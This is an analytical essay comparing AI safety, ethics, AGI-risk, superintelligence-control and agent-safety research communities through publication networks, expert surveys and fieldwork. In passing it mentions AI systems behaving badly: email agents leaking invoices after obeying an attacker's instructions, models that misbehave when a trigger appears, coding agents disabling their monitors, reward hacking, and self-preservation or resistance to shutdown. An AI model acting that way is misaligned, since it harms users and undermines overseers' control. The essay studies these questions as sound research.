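People who explain the same incident differently may still belong to one community if they write papers together and cite each other. Publication records are good evidence of this because they cover thousands of researchers and don't depend on what the researchers say about their field. However, the most detailed network study examines the neighbouring divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Other studies map topics within AI safety, but none samples the four fields separately.

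### The divide between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to determine from each title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

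Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify the papers. They counted papers with only safety keywords as safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as ethics (2,959), and the remaining 609 as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

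They report three main results:

- **Links within a group.** 83.1% of links join two authors from the same group.
- **Dependence on a few people.** A shortest path is the shortest chain of co-authors between two people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics.
- **Distance.** Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps. With randomly assigned labels, the figure would be 21.5%.

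They conclude that the communities are divided by social structure as well as rhetoric, and that contact between them depends on a handful of people.

### How well the figures support a divide

Most of the 58.0% comes from a few prolific authors who connect any two groups in the network, not from anything specific to safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the labels, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths between the two groups, only about five percentage points less than with the real labels. When they kept each author's number of links but joined people at random, the figure was 38.3%.

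The evidence that these connections are fragile has a similar problem. When the 100 best-connected authors are removed, the share of paths running through the top 1% falls to zero, which the paper presents as a collapse. But 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 would take out most or all of them, and the share also falls to zero in both baselines. The share of paths through the top 5% is more informative. Removing 200 authors lowers it from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with random links. The real network therefore holds up slightly better than the one with shuffled labels and much better than the one with random links.

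The 83.1% is harder to interpret. Just over half of the authors in the network (51.0%) are mixed, so many links should involve at least one mixed author. But the published figures seem to leave no room for a mixed group. According to the paper, 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their own group. For every link between the groups, there would then be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a group would be

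(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%,

which is exactly the published total. The same calculation also reproduces the totals after the removal of top authors, to within rounding, so this is probably not a coincidence. It suggests that the researchers either left the mixed authors out or put each of them on one side.

The 83.1% figure must include some people who published on both safety and ethics, although the paper describes them as "exclusively focused" on one. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, so someone with only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords. If everyone with both kinds of keywords were left out, every link would be within a group and the figure would be 100%.

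Labelling authors by papers they wrote together also pushes the figure up. Suppose a coin toss decides the subject of every paper, and every author writes three. Take two authors who share one of their three papers, on safety. Each has a 75% chance of ending up with mostly safety papers, so the chance that both end up on the same side is

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%,

although nobody in this example prefers to work with their own kind. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so the shuffled network is too easy to beat. The real figure is well above 62.5%, and some preference for one's own group probably remains, but nobody can tell how much until someone labels each author by the papers that the two co-authors did not share.

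The distances between authors give a different picture from the headline:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety author than a randomly chosen ethics author. By seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant. This looks like a well-connected safety community next to a more loosely connected ethics one, rather than two closed camps. The ethics community may be more loosely connected because its papers have fewer authors. There are slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, but 7,264 people wrote only about ethics and 9,634 only about safety.

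The publication records therefore support the claim that safety and ethics researchers work together less than they would by chance, but not the claim that the two fields are isolated and linked only by a few people.

The study groups the four fields under one safety label from the start, so even a perfect measurement of this divide would not show whether they are one community. One heading in its list of safety keywords covers loss of control, agentic AI, containment, corrigibility and the shutdown problem. Prompt injection is under a second heading, with deception and sandbagging, and existential risk is under a third, but all of them count towards the same label. The network would therefore show people who study prompt injection and people who study shutdown as safety researchers even if the two groups had never met.

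The sample also leaves out much of the relevant work. The language model had instructions to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats, which may have excluded some research on agent safety. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and online forums, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. Much of the work on superintelligence appears there, so the network provides very little evidence about researchers working on superintelligence.

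The divide between safety and ethics research might still suggest where to look for a similar one among the four fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) finds that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety research has mostly tried to anticipate risks from future AI capabilities. Agent safety and superintelligence control differ in much the same way, because ag ​ents already cause harm, such as when email assistants leak invoices, while superintelligence does not yet exist. If that difference keeps safety and ethics researchers apart, it could also separate researchers whom Roytburg and Miller group together.

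### Groups within alignment research

An older study comes closer to the question. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected alignment research from several sources, mainly the Alignment Forum and preprints. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups, which the researchers named after skimming some articles in each:

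- **Agent alignment** is about systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reinforcement learning.
- **Tool alignment** is about systems that turn an input into an output, which in 2022 included large language models.
- **Alignment foundations** tries to establish basic concepts for present and future alignment research.
- **Value alignment** is about finding out what people prefer and stopping systems from acting against it.
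- **AI governance** is about how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI.

The researchers' own summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, describes the foundations group as "largely disconnected" from work on agents and tools. That group contained most of the field's seminal work, but comparatively few people wrote most of it. The most prolific authors also differed greatly from group to group, except for Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Corrigibility paper and published in all five groups.

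This is some evidence that different people worked on the theory of advanced AI and on existing systems. But the distance between groups measures how similar the texts are, not who cites whom. Most of the foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that differences in format between forum posts and preprints affect the numbers. The same argument might therefore appear in different places on their map depending on where its author published it.

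Part of the gap between foundations and agent alignment was also due to missing papers. The researchers had noticed a suspicious fall in the number of recent preprints in their collection, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and used it to search for ones they had missed. The papers it found filled some of the gap.

The distinction between tools and agents is also less clear now. In 2022, a typical tool was a language model, and a typical agent was a separate system trained by reinforcement learning. Agents now often run on language models, and in the recent experiments on refusals, the same model received the same request in both roles. If someone repeated the study today, these two groups might well merge, or divide differently, for example into work on accidents and work on attacks.

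### A different field in different databases

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), gives a very different impression of the field, largely because they searched different sources. In November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers containing both a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read these and kept 383, excluding any without a clear explanation of why safe AI was needed.

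The study also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters: safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and human and social concerns such as trust and accountability. It then sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, for example when a classifier has to learn from wrongly labelled pictures. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

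So the group closest to Kirchner and colleagues' foundations work is the smallest group here. The two results are compatible, because a search for "robust" in peer-reviewed journals will find many papers on noisy data, and a search of the Alignment Forum will find many theoretical posts about agents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out the forums and most preprints. Their evidence supports their main claim, that much AI safety research has no special connection to existential risk. It doesn't show that the people who work on noisy labels and the people who work on shutdown read each other's papers.

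They do point out a shared vocabulary, especially in reinforcement learning, where terms like corrigibility and adversarial robustness appear in work on both near and distant problems. But shared terms are weak evidence of a shared research community. Roytburg and Miller's study found a separation between two groups that both use words like "transparency".

The boundaries of AI safety have moved since Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas for *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*. They treated AI ethics, AI policy, fairness and privacy as parts of AI safety. A paper on biased hiring software would therefore be safety research in their count but ethics research in Roytburg and Miller's.

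In 2020, interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) had few papers, and Juric and colleagues described both topics as focused on long-term goals. Six years later, OpenAI used the term "reward hacking" to explain an attack on a real company. A topic can move from a distant concern to an everyday one while keeping the same name, so a study that sorts papers into near and distant problems will need updating often.

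Their searches also returned many papers on ordinary machine learning. Decision trees appeared as a keyword 1,017 times and fuzzy systems 929 times, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. They also note that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons, so publication counts leave that work out.

Searching for the word "alignment" is no easier. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts of language-processing papers from 2022 to 2025. Annotators read the 790 most promising titles and abstracts and found 497 papers on alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and with how AI should behave in society. When the annotators recorded what models were meant to be aligned to in each of these 281 papers, they used the label "underspecified" most often. Anyone sorting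 such papers into the four fields by their abstracts would often have to guess.

### Counts of papers and people

Few recent counts of papers exist, and they do not use the four names. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divides credit for each paper among the institutions that wrote it. Safety and reliability accounted for 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%) and 255 of 1,272 company papers (20%). The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and research on the safety of agents was "notably absent".

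That absence might suggest that agent safety developed outside the companies that do much of the alignment research, but it may partly reflect how the study sorted papers. It placed several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other headings instead of behavioural risks. The count also stops before Google DeepMind's paper on networks of agents and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, so it is out of date on this point.

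Counts of people depend even more on definitions. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, some 600 of them in technical research. A reader commented that the estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100, and that revisions to past years always seem to go up. This is probably because each new count includes safety researchers whom earlier counts missed. People are easiest to miss if their organisations don't call their work AI safety, and these could include many who protect agents from attackers.

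In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate is rough and meant to show how little companies spend on safety compared with capabilities, and it doesn't break down the total by the four fields. None of these counts breaks down funding by field either.

### A study that compares all four fields

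A better study would sample each of the four fields separately, from the places where its researchers publish. These would include computer-security conferences for agent safety, and forum posts, technical reports and books for superintelligence control. People who work under each name would choose the first documents, and the study team would add others by following citations. A document could belong to several samples, so that the study could measure how much the fields overlap.

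The next step is to count the citations and co-authorships that connect each pair of fields, and compare them with the numbers expected if researchers had no preference between fields. Suppose agent-safety papers contain 2,000 citations to documents in the four samples, and 15% of the documents they could have cited are about superintelligence control. With no preference, about 300 citations would go to that field. If only 60 do, the link is a fifth as strong as expected. The baseline would need to account for each document's age and popularity, because famous papers attract more citations and papers can't cite work that doesn't exist yet. For co-authorships, it would also need to assign each person to a field using only papers the pair did not write together.

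Different results would mean different things:

| Pattern of links | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All six pairs of fields are close to the expected level | One community |
| AGI risk and superintelligence control are closely linked, but agent safety is not | At least two communities |
| Superintelligence papers cite tests of agents, but not the reverse | One field uses the other's evidence without influencing its work |
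| The fields share a few famous references but hardly any authors | A common background without much collaboration |

Citations could show something that co-authorship cannot, because they can go in one direction, as in the third pattern. They are also noisier. One paper on prompt injection might cite Bostrom's book in its first sentence and never mention it again, while another might take a method from research on untrustworthy AI and test it against attackers. Someone would have to read a random sample of the citations and record which borrow a method or a result. Even then, the study could settle only whether the fields share a community, not whether their problems share a cause or a remedy.

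Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use parts of this design in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, which compares five branches of AI from 2000 to 2024 on twelve measures of impact, collaboration and authorship. They find that all five have become more open to other disciplines but still differ in structure. For example, collaboration with industry has shrunk in machine learning but strongly drives research on the web and information retrieval. The same measures could show whether research on agent safety depends on companies in a way that research on AGI risk does not.

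*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a model for comparing research papers. The registered plan is to sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and have two people code each one for the same five features. So far, one person has coded ten papers in a pilot. None had independent verification, and none of those on interpretability or on training with human feedback tested the worst case. Ten papers are too few to compare the areas, and only one is on robustness. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would include no such papers about 6% of the time. A larger sample could show whether the four fields accept the same kinds of evidence, which matters if one field is to rely on another's results.

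The study would also need to separate citations by year, because most of the records described here end before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. If citations between agent safety and superintelligence control rise after that, the incident may have brought the two communities closer together. Citations of the incident itself would show only that the fields share an example, unless they also cite each other's accounts of it.

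## What surveys, interviews and fieldwork show about researchers' views

Co-authorship records don't show what researchers believe, because people can write papers together without agreeing about what AI will do. Field (2025) asked researchers directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

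### What machines will want and whether people can stop them

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for seven of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
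| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ much more on whether people can switch off a machine than on whether it will try to preserve itself. Safety researchers are 1.4 to 1.6 points below the other two groups on the off switch, but less than 0.4 points above them on self-preservation. At face value, many people outside AI safety accept something like instrumental convergence but expect that simply switching the system off would deal with it.

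The survey's wording makes this less certain. The full statement was that these drives will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. In instrumental convergence, self-preservation is a means to other goals, so someone who accepts the theory could reasonably reject the statement. The off-switch statement doesn't specify which AIs it covers. An expert might think a company can always switch off a coding agent but could not switch off a superintelligence, and the survey allowed only one answer for both.

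Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI, which gives them more reason to treat experiments on current models as evidence about AGI. But people can worry about AGI without expecting it to come from these methods. One respondent complained that people assume those who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

### Two camps or one scale

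Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to have self-preservation drives and want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs also varied with whether respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about switching systems off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

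The evidence for the two worldviews is a network in which Field linked any two answers with a significant correlation of at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, someone who agrees with one statement more than average has about a 58% chance of also agreeing more than average with the other. Correlations like these would appear if people formed two camps, but also if their views ranged from unworried to very worried, with most people near the middle. The analysis cannot distinguish these possibilities because Field grouped beliefs, not people.

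The number of camps may also depend on the method. *AI discourse analyzed*, a forum post, used an AI system to summarise the views of about 740 social media accounts and then sorted the accounts into five groups. It separates "The Pragmatic Safety Establishment" from "The High P(doom)ers", whom Field's scheme would probably put together. This is weak evidence, since the accounts are not a sample of researchers and a language model interpreted their posts, but it suggests that people who worry about AI may disagree about what the problem is.

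### What seven safety researchers can show

Field's survey included fewer safety researchers than the reported percentages suggest. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they all match a group of 86, made up of 57, 14, 8 and 7 people. Every average rating from the safety researchers is also a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), so probably only seven of the eight rated the statements.

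Even a sample of seven can be informative when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The seven ratings of the off-switch statement add up to 9, so at least five people strongly disagreed with it. None agreed, since a single rating of 4 would have brought the total to at least 10. If one person had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have risen only to 1.86, still well below the other groups.

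The result on self-preservation is much more fragile. If a single safety researcher had answered three points lower, their group's average would have fallen from 3.71 to 3.29, slightly below the academic and industry averages. The survey therefore can't show whether safety researchers differ from the others on this point, let alone how people who work on AGI risk compare with people who work on agent safety.

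Most of the seven safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. They have probably read many of the same papers and discussed them with each other, so their answers are weaker evidence of the field's views than seven answers from across the field would be. Someone who defends agents against prompt injection might well have chosen "industry" or "academic" as a profession, and the survey would then have counted their views as coming from outside AI safety.

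### Knowing the word and accepting the idea

Field attributes much of the disagreement to unfamiliarity with safety research. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but Field explains in the body of the paper that this is the share who said they knew the concept well or a fair amount. In Field's table, 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the other 63% had heard of it. The abstract therefore makes the experts look considerably less informed than they were.

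Even so, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, so more people accepted a version of the idea than knew its name well. Researchers can share a belief about what causes failures without sharing a vocabulary. Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. None of the four safety concepts Field asked about was specific to agent safety, so the answers don't show whether people who worry about superintelligence would recognise a term like prompt injection.

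Field found that 15% of the people familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group was only about 25 people, so 15% is about four. If the group included the seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed, the share among the other 18 would be about 22%, which is still lower than 41%. It is unclear whether familiarity with scalable oversight changes people's views, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

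In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, such as Russell's 2014 warning about misaligned utility functions or, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern about AI rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. If people were sceptical mainly because they had not encountered the arguments, reading one should have changed some minds. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

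### How a community forms around AI safety

Fieldwork can show how people come to hold the views that surveys record. The main ethnographic study of AI safety is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups share an interest in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and in longtermism, which emphasises the welfare of people in the far future. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community in four settings: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

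In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that her team began with the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Many of the people the team found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. These people tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on web forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it.

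Forums can strengthen a community partly by controlling who joins the conversation. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how LessWrong, a forum where people discuss these ideas, has moderators review every newcomer's first contribution and gives some members' votes more weight than others'. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoids academia's drawbacks but may also lack some of its strengths.

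This is good evidence that many people who work on AGI risk, superintelligence control and alignment belong to one community. But the study started with the FTX Future Fund, which supported longtermist causes, so such a community was easy to find. A security engineer who had never applied for a grant from such a fund would be unlikely to appear in the study. Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately leave parallel communities, such as AI ethics, mostly out of their analysis. The study therefore doesn't show whether agent safety is part of the same community or a separate one.

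Members of the community didn't always agree with its ideas, either. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took Future Fund money as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. She also met people wearing effective-altruist merchandise who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." A map of grants or friendships would have included these people in the community, although they might have given quite different answers about what AI safety is for.

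Ahmed is a critic of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she raises the concern that journalists on philanthropic fellowships may be "laundering that ideology" through major media. Field is inclined the other way and warns that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". These commitments may have influenced what each of them chose to ask, though they don't make the observations false. Ahmed and her colleagues also ran a separate project on the working practices of alignment researchers, which Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced as research in progress. Ahmed says they asked people what it means to work on alignment and how they know whether they are making progress. Answers to those questions would be more useful here than another account of the community's values.

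### What researchers accept as evidence

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics how they regard research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments, as a source of evidence compared with automated tests and simulations. They surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which includes work on ethics and values.

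Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area, which suggests that the boundaries between areas are not very firm. But people who attend a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together are probably unusually willing to cross those boundaries. Even in this group, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

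The disciplines mostly agreed about how serious different risks are. Of four scenarios, respondents considered human extinction and biased decisions more serious, and the erosion of people's skills and biased decisions more imminent. The only clear difference between disciplines was that governance researchers saw the risks as more imminent. By contrast, Field's groups were up to two points apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. This may be because Bo and colleagues surveyed only people who already work on safety or ethics, while most of Field's respondents work on machine learning in general. People who work on AI's harms may therefore disagree more with other researchers than with each other.

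They agreed less about methods. Bo and colleagues estimated how much more useful people thought research with human participants was than other methods. For sociotechnical researchers, the advantage was 0.74 points on the rating scale. It was 0.33 points smaller for future risks than for current ones, and 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers. If the 0.74 refers to a serious current risk and the effects simply add up, a technical researcher considering a serious future risk would have almost no preference:

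0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09.

This is understandable, because there is no superintelligence for volunteers to supervise, whereas agent-safety researchers can watch people use an email assistant and see which requests they approve without reading. But some proposed remedies for superintelligence also depend on facts about people. The off-switch game, for example, depends on how often the human judge is wrong, which researchers need human participants to measure. According to Bo and colleagues, existing work on scalable oversight involves people but treats them as part of the test instead of studying them.

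The interviews suggest several reasons why such research is rare. One technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another criticised the opposite habit of inventing a scale from 0 to 100 and declaring it the measure of goodness. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of people using AI. In the survey, lack of time was the most important obstacle overall, followed by lack of funding. Researchers may therefore choose different methods even when they agree about the problem.

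Some interviewees said that the safety and ethics communities have the same goals, and one thought that their methods differ but "the mental structure is the same". Others were less satisfied. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher thought that the conference's attempts to connect the two communities "didn't quite work this year". All the interviewees were volunteers, and Bo and colleagues, who all have experience with research involving human participants, acknowledge that people who are sceptical of such research are probably underrepresented.

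### The question these studies leave out

None of these three studies asked researchers whether AI safety, AGI risk, superintelligence control and agent safety are one problem, or asked them to rank the risks from agents. Field divides people by profession and Bo and colleagues by discipline, so a technical researcher in either survey could work on prompt injection, shutdown or both. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) comes closer to a survey of priorities, because its interviewer asked people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024 which research direction would most reduce existential risk. But that question assumes that reducing existential risk is the aim, and the people who answered it were not a representative sample.

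Asking people about a particular result would be more informative than asking whether the four fields are one problem, since they could mean any of four things by "yes". Suppose a new training method halves the rate at which coding agents disable their monitors. A survey could ask people in each field how much this would change their estimate of the chance that humans could control a superintelligence. If they answered "not at all", a follow-up question could ask whether they think a superintelligence would fail for a different reason, or for the same reason but in a way that defeats the training. The survey could also ask superintelligence researchers whether a solution to the shutdown problem would protect an email assistant.

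Such a survey would need many more people than Field's. If about half of a random sample say that a result carries over, the margin of error is about 37 percentage points with seven people and about 10 with 100. Reaching 100 people in each field could be difficult. If a tenth of the roughly 600 technical researchers at AI safety organisations replied, as in Field's survey, they would give only 60 answers to divide among the fields.

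## What is lost by merging the four discussions and by separating them

Without such a survey, funders, companies and governments have to decide for themselves whether to treat the four fields as one. If they merge fields that study different problems, they can mistake progress on one problem for progress on another. If they separate fields that study the same problem, people may miss results they need.

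### Good news about the wrong problem

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger lists five confusions that the word "alignment" tends to cause and argues that they all make the situation look better than it is.

The first distinction is between being aligned and seeming aligned. When a company calls a model aligned, Krueger says, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company's staff. Developers shape a model's behaviour by trial and error, much as people train a dog with treats, rather than writing goals into its code, so they can't easily find out what goals it has learned. The experiments on emergent misalignment support him, because some remedies left a model that could pass an ordinary test but misbehave when a particular trigger appeared.

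Alignment is also a matter of degree, although people talk as if a model were either aligned or not. Krueger says that nobody knows how aligned a model has to be, and the answer depends on the model's job. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every thousand tasks. In a translation app, that means one bad sentence in a thousand, which most users would accept. If the same model makes 1,000 payments a month for a company, about one payment a month will go wrong.

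A third confusion is mistaking an obedient tool for a trustworthy agent. According to Krueger, today's agents still mostly follow an instruction and then wait for another. He expects them to give way to agents that guess what the user would want next and do it, because such agents need less human attention. Obeying instructions well is weak evidence that a model would make good choices without them. Moving from chat to tool use is a smaller change, yet in one of the earlier experiments it made all eight models refuse harmful requests less often.

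The last two possible confusions are assuming that current techniques will work on a superintelligence and assuming that solving the technical problem guarantees a good outcome. Krueger disputes the second assumption, pointing out that AI systems could end up aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people, or could help a small group seize power.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* adds a commercial reason for such confusions. Developers trained earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude on comparisons between pairs of answers, rewarding the more helpful, harmless and honest one. The essay compares this to a focus group and argues that it produces a chatbot that sounds good. When the essay's author asked both chatbots to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei. They had learned to avoid slurs but still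 reproduced the stereotype. The essay concludes that building a product people will buy and preventing extinction are different problems.

That conclusion is too strong if training for one purpose also helps with the other, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that it sometimes does. Rewarding good behaviour in health conversations also reduced cheating on coding tasks. Neither essay identifies a decision that went wrong because somebody misunderstood the word. Krueger even describes a benefit of the looser meaning, which is that problems most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their work almost overnight after GPT-3.

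His claim that the confusions all point towards optimism also depends on his choice of the word "alignment". Because "alignment" names a success, people who stretch it tend to claim too much success. Stretching a term for failure, such as "loss of control", tends to overstate the failure instead. If a newspaper reports ten leaked invoices as a loss of control, readers may think the email assistant was resisting its owner, when it was only following a stranger's instructions.

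### Describing ordinary safety work in terms of extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry about this opposite effect. They think tying AI safety closely to extinction may exclude researchers who approach safety from another direction. It could also mislead the public into thinking that the field deals only with extinction, and it may lead people who doubt the forecasts to resist safety measures.

The review of 383 papers doesn't measure any of these drawbacks. Exclusion would be especially hard to measure from published papers, because people who stayed away from the field didn't publish in it.

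Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence about resistance. They say that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. All four work for organisations with an interest in public campaigns, and people can fail to mobilise without being resistant.

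*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) expresses a doubt closer to the one Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have in mind. It challenges recent arguments that AI agents would seek power, and says that the policy interest in existential risk needs a correspondingly strong argument. Someone who shares this doubt might still want companies to test whether their agents leak patient records, but might oppose a bill that justified those tests by the danger of extinction.

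The fear of extinction has also brought safety work money and political attention that it might not otherwise have had. The same paper mentions the 2023 British summit, a California bill and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say existential risk remains an important subject and that they don't want to diminish it.

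### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The worry about misleading the public resembles a more common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not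 affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
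|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Five of the six ratings rose, though mostly by amounts that could be chance. The impact rating in Study 2 fell, with a p-value of 0.051 after adjustment for multiple tests, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The adjustment was reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass an unadjusted test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The larger third study did not find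 the same fall. Averaging the two studies' impact results with equal weight gives a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could also be chance.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring about the second drawback too. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, so they had not come to see extinction as its main danger. But nobody asked them what they thought "AI safety" meant.

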